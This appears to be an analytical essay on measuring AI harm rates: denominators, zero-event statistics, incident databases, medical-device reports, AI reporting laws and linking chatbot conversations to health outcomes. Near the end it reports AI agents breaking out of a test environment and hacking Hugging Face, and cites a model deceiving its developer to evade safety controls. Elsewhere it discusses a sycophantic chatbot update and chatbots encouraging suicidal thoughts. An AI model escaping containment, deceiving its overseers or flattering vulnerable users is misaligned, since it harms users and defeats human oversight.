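Narayanan and Kapoor admit in AI as Normal Technology that "AI psychosis" surprised most observers. But a few people had foreseen the danger, including the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the surprise fits their view. They argue that cars and social media also had effects nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, and that some widely predicted harms of AI, such as election manipulation, have not happened. They conclude that institutions should be ready to respond quickly to harms they didn't foresee. The withdrawal of the sycophantic update is a good example of such a response and supports their claim that people can still control a technology's effects after its release.

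But almost any unexpected harm would fit a view that predicts surprises, so this case is weak evidence for that view. It is stronger evidence against the argument that slow diffusion means little high-stakes use has happened yet. Adam Raine's conversations were high-stakes by any reasonable definition, whether or not they caused his death, and he needed only a phone and some free time to start them. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred remedy also depends on somebody noticing the harm, and Raine's parents learned about the conversations only after he had died.

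## Choosing the denominator of a harm rate

By December 2026, a San Francisco court was handling 33 lawsuits together that accuse ChatGPT of contributing to suicides and other harm. Whether that is a lot depends on what we divide it by:

harm rate = incidents ÷ exposure

Dividing the 33 cases by the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025 gives one case per 24 million users, while dividing them by the 1.2 million who showed signs of suicidal planning gives one per 36,000. Neither is a real harm rate, because a lawsuit isn't a proven harm and the cases arose over a long period. But the second figure is at least based on the group exposed to most of the harm in question.

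### Flights, reactors and robotaxis

Most aircraft accidents happen around take-off and landing, so a long flight is not much more dangerous than a short one. Suppose two airlines each have one fatal crash per five million departures, but one flies 300 miles on average and the other 3,000. They are equally safe per departure, but the long-haul airline looks ten times safer per mile. In an extreme case, the Space Shuttle had fewer fatal accidents per mile than American cars do, even though two of its 135 missions killed everyone on board, because the fleet covered about 540 million miles. Counting AI harm per token would have the same flaw.

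Nuclear engineers usually count accidents per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If we count Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as three severe accidents, the rate is one per 6,700 reactor-years. But three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors rather than accidents gives one per 4,000. The reactor-year is a sensible unit for predicting accidents because a reactor's fuel is dangerous even when the plant produces little power. Comparing nuclear power with coal would require deaths per unit of electricity instead.

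Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crashes with those of human drivers over the same number of miles. Its latest comparison covers more than 270 million miles through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, regardless of who was at fault.

The figure for serious crashes depends on very few events, so luck matters. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the numbers behind the previous update. Waymo had 45 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%, which implies about 48 crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo. If we treat the human figure as exact, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 82%, which would still be excellent, to 99%. The reduction in injury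 crashes is more certain because it compares about 155 crashes with about 860.

The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo (2023) wrote that a meaningful comparison has to account for road types, traffic, weather and hours of operation. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, but that analysts see limits in the data, including that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete.

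Empty taxis also complicate the comparison, because a driverless taxi travels some of its miles with nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. But even if half of Waymo's miles were empty, and we removed those miles and kept all the crashes, Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Its record is good evidence of safety on the roads where it drives. We have that evidence partly because odometers measure how far cars travel, and nobody has an equivalent measure for medical advice.

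### How harmless uses hide dangerous ones

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 chatbot uses are high-stakes, and that one in 1,000 high-stakes uses causes harm, compared with one in a million low-stakes uses. The pooled rate, which counts all uses together, is about 21 harms per million uses. The table shows the results for a billion uses, and then the results if low-stakes use grows tenfold while high-stakes use stays level.

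| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes uses | 20 million | 20 million |
| Low-stakes uses | 980 million | 9.8 billion |
| Harms from high-stakes uses | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Harms from low-stakes uses | 980 | 9,800 |
| Harms per million uses | 21 | 3 |

The pooled rate falls by more than 85%, although neither kind of use has become safer and total harms have risen by 42%. A company could publish this rate in good faith and still mislead readers.

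Conversely, if the high-stakes share doubled from 2% to 4%, the pooled rate would nearly double to 41 per million, and an unchanged product would appear to be getting worse. This could easily happen to a chatbot that people start to trust with harder questions.

The solution is to calculate a separate rate for each kind of use. Waymo did something similar when it split crashes into 11 types in a paper covering its first 56.7 million miles. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down 92%, and crashes that injured cyclists 82%. A chatbot company would first have to sort conversations by how much harm a wrong answer could do, which OpenAI's published categories don't do.

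### What a clean record rules out

Often nobody has seen any harm. If each use has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of no harm in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, which gives the 95% upper limit of 3/*n* applied earlier to chest-pain questions, known to statisticians as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure, provided they had treated more than 30 patients.

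By this rule, 30,000 uses without harm rule out only harm rates above about 1 in 10,000. If just 2% of those uses were high-stakes, only 600 are relevant, and the rate of harm in high-stakes use could still be as high as 1 in 200. Both limits assume that somebody would have noticed any harm.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. American drivers have about one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need roughly 300 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. Waymo's 270 million miles would fall just short even if nobody had died.

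Showing that a fleet is slightly safer takes far more driving. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower than human drivers'. Over 5.4 billion miles, humans would have about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. Chance commonly moves a count of that size by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is only just convincing.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove safety before release, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to do it. They were right about test fleets, but Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week because it carries paying passengers. Grazebrook (2016), who worked at Airbus, suggested on an engineers' mailing list that realistic road tests put the public at just as much risk as a gradual, well-monitored release would.

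In the same discussion, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, since about a million miles would then be enough. He reasoned that seat belts and air bags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016) replied that the driverless cars would have to face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. Researchers could apply Bishop's shortcut to chatbots by counting dangerous answers, which are much more common than deaths. But nobody knows what fraction of dangerous answers lead to an injury, so counting them would not yet give a rate of harm.

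The rule of three also requires independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of a statistics textbook notes. Chatbot conversations often don't meet these conditions, because a model that mishandles one case will probably mishandle similar ones. For example, most of ChatGPT Health's failures on Mount Sinai's emergency cases involved asthma, and a thousand safe answers about strokes would not have revealed the problem.

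Statisticians can adjust for this by reducing *n* to an effective number of uses:

effective uses = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of near-identical uses of each kind, and *ρ* is how closely their outcomes match, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose the 30,000 clean uses consist of 300 kinds of question, with 100 people asking each. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 30,000 uses count as about 2,750 independent uses, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. If *ρ* is 1, they count as only 300, and the limit is 1 in 100.

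### When experience carries over

Ignoring what people learned from earlier systems would be wasteful. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when an event hasn't happened yet, analysts should use all the available information, not just the most cautious limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the rule of three can make comparisons between treatments incoherent. Under that rule, a new medical tool with 300 uses and no observed harm has an upper limit of 1 in 100, so it could look worse than an old tool known to harm 1 patient in 200, just because fewer people have tried it.

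The difficulty is deciding how much an older model's record should count. Suppose the old model had a million high-stakes uses without harm and its successor has had 30,000, also without harm. If the old uses count in full, the upper limit on the new model's harm rate is about 1 in 343,000. If each counts for a tenth of a new one, the limit is about 1 in 43,000, and if they count for nothing, it is 1 in 10,000. The limit depends far more on how similar the two models are judged to be than on another few thousand harmless uses.

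It is reasonable to learn about high-stakes use from low-stakes use. The same model may suggest a recipe and answer a question about chest pain, so general faults such as inventing facts can show up where they do little harm. Ordinary users noticed the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update, and withdrawing the update presumably also protected some people with delusions who had never reported the problem.

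Many dangerous failures depend on details that never come up in casual use, such as a symptom the patient forgot to mention or months of private conversation about suicide. So although a fault in low-stakes use is a useful warning about high-stakes use, finding no faults there is very little reassurance.

Experience probably carries over better between versions of one product used for the same task. Developers can rerun old tests and past failures on each new model. Newer general-purpose models did about as well overall as ChatGPT Health on Mount Sinai's scenarios. This is some evidence of continuity, but the models may have made different mistakes.

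The April 2025 update is the obvious counterexample, because a long clean record under the previous version would have given no warning of it.

Cumulative totals can hide such a change. Waymo's record combines many versions of its software, and only 50 million of its 270 million miles were driven from April to June 2026. If a new version had doubled the rate of injury crashes in those months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Anyone relying on the total could mistake that for ordinary variation. Companies that update their systems often should therefore publish incidents and exposure for each version as well as the cumulative total.

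### Official lists of consequential AI

Another approach is to list the consequential systems themselves, as British regulators do when they ask banks to rate the materiality of each use. US federal agencies, other than the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. They reported 3,611 uses for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the increase at nearly 70%. The difference probably comes from the 2024 total, which PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives as 2,133.

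Only 1,818 of these systems were at the pilot stage or fully deployed, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that agencies labelled 445 of the uses "high-impact", or 12.3% of the total. In 2024, 351 uses had equivalent labels, or 16.5%. Part of the fall in share came from NASA, which went from 18 listed uses to 425, mainly because it began reporting research projects. Only one of NASA's uses has the label. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been about 14%.

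The definition also became narrower. In 2024 the labels covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, but in 2025 AI had to be "the principal basis" for it. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their label between the two inventories, including machine learning that helps FBI field offices sort threats by priority. If that software ranks a real threat too low, someone could die, even if an officer makes the final decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to determine whether AI was part of the decision at all. Her test would also include advisory uses, which the current one can leave out.

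Even with a better label, the inventory would be a poor denominator because it counts systems rather than decisions. A tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs would count once whether it influenced ten decisions a year or a million. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, also lets agencies certify many commercial products together, although it requires them to list any high-impact use individually. By one official's account in FedScoop, more than three quarters of the major agencies have given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If an employee asks the chatbot whether to reject a benefit claim, the inventory may show only that the agency has a chatbot.

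The inventory is more useful for showing auditors where to look. Brookings found that over 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about how agencies were managing the risks.

The European Union plans a broader register under its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 71* (2026), companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement, must enter them in a database that will be mostly public. They must also register systems in the Act's listed fields that they consider exempt from the high-risk category, which should help outsiders spot doubtful exemptions.

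The register will be late, though. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that most duties for high-risk systems in listed fields now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) says the database should open in the second half of 2027. Lawmakers did not postpone a separate article on registration, so companies may already have to register in a database that doesn't exist yet.

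The new rules also leave out many older systems. A system on the market before the deadline has to comply only if its maker substantially modifies it, though systems that public authorities use have a later deadline of August 2030. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that hiring software released before December 2027 could stay outside the law indefinitely. Institutions often keep predictive tools for many years, so the register could miss many of the systems that already affect people's lives.

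The register will also miss much of the use of newer systems. Private firms that use a high-risk system don't have to register, though they may do so voluntarily, according to Mishcon de Reya. A credit model could therefore have a single entry whether one bank uses it or fifty do. A general chatbot wouldn't be listed just because people ask it about chest pain, since the high-risk category depends largely on what the provider intends a system to do.

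For most safety questions, the best denominator would be the number of high-stakes decisions of one kind that one version of a system influenced. Nobody publishes that number for chatbots, so people have to use the alternatives below.

| Denominator | A question it can help answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | How many people could a faulty update reach? | Most users may never face the harm in question |
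| Messages | How often does a chatbot fail in everyday use? | Growth in harmless messages lowers the rate |
| Tokens | How much computing does AI use require? | Long coding jobs outweigh short medical answers |
| Agents' actions | How often do agents take risky steps? | One decision may involve one action or fifty |
| Firms or hospitals using AI | How widely have institutions adopted it? | A small pilot counts as much as daily use everywhere |
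| Registered high-risk systems | Where should auditors look first? | A system may affect ten people or ten million |
| Miles, scans or loan decisions | Is AI safer than people at the same task? | The AI and the people may face different conditions |
| High-stakes conversations, by model version | How often does this version harm people who rely on it? | Companies would have to classify private conversations and follow up the results |

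## Whether failures are noticed and recorded

Even an accurate count of high-stakes uses teaches us little unless somebody notices the failures. The number of incidents on record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × detection probability

Detection probability is the chance that somebody notices an incident, links it to the AI system and records it. The table compares two hypothetical tools. Tool A could be software that a group of hospitals bought, and Tool B could be a chatbot for the public.

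| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 1 billion |
| True harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Harms | 100 | 1,000 |
| Detection probability | 50% | 1% |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 10 |
| Harm rate implied by the records | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100 million |

Tool B does ten times as much total harm as Tool A, but its maker has only a fifth as many recorded cases to learn from. Tool B is 100 times safer per use, but looks 5,000 times safer in the records. If a news story made people more alert and they noticed 3% of Tool B's failures instead of 1%, its recorded incidents would triple without any change in the product.

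### From a failure to a correction

Recording a failure improves safety only if somebody also investigates it, fixes it and tells others who might have the same problem.

| Step | In an institution | For a private chatbot user |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Colleagues or records may reveal the error | The user may never learn that the answer was wrong |
| Linked to the AI | The institution may have a log of the tool's output | The illness could have worsened anyway, and the doctor may not ask about chatbots |
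| Reported | Staff may fear blame, and managers a lawsuit | There is no obvious place to report it |
| Investigated | Staff can question everyone involved, but may not have access to the supplier's model | The company has the conversation but not the medical records |
| Fixed | The supplier usually has to change the software | The company can change the model for everyone within days |
| Shared | A legal settlement may keep the details secret | The company decides what to publish |

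The first three steps determine the detection probability. If each succeeds half the time, one incident in eight gets recorded. If each succeeds one time in five, fewer than one in a hundred does.

A single institution may also see too few errors to notice a change in risk. Suppose a hospital uses a tool 20,000 times a year, and one use in 10,000 causes a serious error. The hospital would average two serious errors a year, but by chance it would have none in about one year in seven and four or more about as often. Its staff couldn't tell from one year's errors whether the tool had become twice as dangerous, but fifty such hospitals could if they shared their records. Even good records don't help if nobody examines them, as the late validation of Epic's sepsis tool showed.

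A chatbot company, by contrast, can have millions of conversations on file and not know what happened to any of the users afterward. If the woman with chest pain trusts a falsely reassuring answer and dies, her account becomes inactive, just as it would if she recovered and lost interest in the chatbot.

### Databases built from news

The two best-known public lists of AI failures depend mainly on journalists. Volunteers send news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news coverage. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents in the first half of 2026. The OECD's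 monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm.

The OECD's total is higher partly because it can count an event more than once. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its software adds articles to an event for up to four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. A death that makes the news in April and again when the family sues in August could therefore count twice. The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates but depends on just 123 named contributors for 84% of its submissions.

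Both lists favour failures that make good news stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, found that OpenAI was linked to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. That could reflect how many people use ChatGPT, how often it fails, or how much journalists write about it. Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. All the cases came from third parties, such as journalists or regulators, and none included a child's own account.

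Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure how much these lists miss. They looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's results, they found one case from 2024 and three from 2025. They estimated that there were actually 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

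The gap is less shocking than it looks, because the databases mostly record physical harm, and most of those conversations presumably didn't lead to any. The estimates are also probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's figure for the share of users with signs of suicidal planning and assumed ChatGPT responded badly to about 60% of such conversations until July 2025. They based that percentage on OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult conversations, and ordinary ones probably went better.

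They also estimated that such conversations tripled in a year, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to a third. They concluded that chatbots were becoming safer per use while total harm grew, although their model gave this pattern a probability of only 59%. The fall in the failure rate comes from OpenAI's tests, so it isn't independent evidence of improvement. But they are right to estimate exposure and harm separately, which isn't possible with a count of news stories.

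Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals. If a database catches 1% of incidents every year, then harm has doubled when its entries double. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, gives two reasons why the percentage might change. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, while familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. The paper says underreporting is probably by far the larger problem. If use doubled while journalists became half as likely to cover each failure, the count would stay level as harm doubled.

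### Reports about medical devices

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, so the FDA doesn't have to rely on journalists to learn about them. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices that use AI.

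Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. (Babic and colleagues also say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but the four largest product categories in their breakdown add up to only 82%.) We can't conclude that the two products are dangerous, because their makers may be more conscientious about reporting and the FDA's database doesn't show how often people use a device.

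None of the reports included the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% didn't specify whether the reporter was a health professional. The database classified two events as deaths, but both reports indicated that the device wasn't responsible.

Some AI errors are visible only across many patients, so better forms would not solve the whole problem. Suppose a tool tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, and only 30 have it. The tool is wrong, but no single result proves it, since one in five of these patients would not have the disease even if the tool worked perfectly. No doctor would have an individual malfunction to report. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send regulators quarterly updates on how their devices perform and whether the conditions of use have changed. This suits AI better than waiting for complaints, though somebody would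 have to check the manufacturers' figures.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries for reports on 903 AI devices. They found none for 826. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 22 with no reports. The researchers searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports. Even so, a device with no reports in these databases could easily have a serious fault.

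In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system to replace its separate databases for drugs, vaccines and devices. Device reports were due to move there by the end of May, but companies' reporting duties didn't change, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). The new system should make reports easier to search, but it won't supply facts missing from them. Device rules don't cover a general chatbot that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device, even if people use it to diagnose themselves.

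### What AI laws require companies to report

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a loss of control that results in death or injury, according to the National Law Review. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. The public can also submit reports through a confidential portal on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The National Law Review reports that the state is due to start publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027.

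At least one serious AI failure has already fallen outside the reporting requirements of California's AI safety law. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so agents can break into a company's computers without triggering a report. In August, OpenAI itself called for amendments to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, also recommends making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

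The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and Latham & Watkins expected the European Commission's guidance on this to apply from August 2026. Because most other duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or later, it is unclear how much reporting Article 73 will produce before then. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a form for these reports and said that filing one isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That may make companies a little less reluctant to report.

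Such reports could be much more useful than news articles. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a draft of the EU's code of practice under which companies would report the chain of events, the root cause and the outputs that led to the incident. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two articles go to different authorities and nobody has to combine or publish them. Other developers might therefore never hear of a failure that their own models share.

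None of these duties helps much if the company doesn't know about the harm. The 15-day deadline, for example, starts when the company discovers the harm, so it never starts in the case of the woman with chest pain.

### How drug regulators find a harm and measure it

Drug regulators also have to look for rare harms among millions of people they can't observe. They use voluntary reports to find possible problems and medical records to measure them.

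Patients and doctors can report any side effect they suspect. The FDA has been processing about six million reports a year across all the products it regulates. It says that reports have limitations, but that clusters of them can point to unknown risks. Suppose it has 600 reports about a new drug, and 30 of them (5%) mention liver failure. If only 1% of reports about other drugs mention it, the new drug deserves a closer look. But the FDA can't calculate the rate of liver failure from these reports alone, because the 30 cases could have come from 10,000 patients or 10 million.

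Researchers can estimate the rate by linking prescriptions to hospital records. Suppose 40 of 200,000 people who took the drug went to hospital with liver failure, compared with 10 of 200,000 who took an alternative. If the groups are otherwise similar, the drug causes about 15 more cases per 100,000 patients than the alternative. This works even if nobody at the hospital suspected the drug, because the records show who took it and who fell ill.

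The first American vaccine against rotavirus, a stomach infection, shows how the two methods work together. By July 1999, less than a year after its launch, officials had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in vaccinated babies, and they recommended suspending its use. Researchers then examined medical records and estimated one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants, which they couldn't have done from the 15 reports alone. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

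News stories and lawsuits already bring some chatbot failures to light, as voluntary reports would, but they do it poorly. Hospitals could get better information with little effort by asking emergency patients whether they had consulted a chatbot first. Chatbots have no equivalent of linked records yet.

### Joining conversations to outcomes

With adult users' permission, chatbot companies' records of what their models told people could be linked to health services' records of who became ill. The company would label each conversation about new symptoms with its date, subject and model version. An independent body, such as a national statistics office, would match the labels to hospital records and publish only totals. Denmark's statistics office has already linked workers' survey answers about chatbots to official records of their pay.

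People who ask a chatbot about chest pain are more likely to be ill than people who don't, so comparing the two groups would make chatbots look dangerous. It would be fairer to compare versions of a model, which a company could do by giving a new version to a random half of its consenting users and keeping the rest on the old one. Suppose 100,000 people in each half ask about new symptoms, and 100 of those with the old version later reach hospital dangerously late, compared with 150 of those with the new one. That gap is about three times what chance would typically produce, so the company should withdraw the new version. If the numbers were 10 and 15, chance could easily explain the difference, so even a study of this size would miss the rarest harms.

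A chatbot could also ask users a few days later what happened. This would be cheaper and wouldn't require medical records, but people who had died or were in intensive care wouldn't answer.

The main objection is privacy. A file that combined people's private conversations with their medical histories would be valuable to blackmailers, and a court might order its release. People who knew that researchers could follow them up might also stop telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and some of them may have nobody else to tell.

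Supporters could reply that the statistics office needs only the labels, not the conversations, and can delete names after matching. OpenAI already classifies conversations to estimate how many users are in crisis, so the labelling wouldn't be new. These are good answers to concerns about leaks, although a label such as "overdose" is sensitive even without the conversation. Asking for consent also limits the discouraging effect to people who agreed to take part.

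Studying only conversations that people consent to share would bias the results, because people in crisis are probably among the least willing to share theirs. Such a study would be much better at measuring the effects of ordinary medical advice than at measuring what happens to people in crisis. After a suicide, coroners could request the person's conversations with the chatbot. They would learn what it had told people who died, but not how many others it had helped to stay alive.
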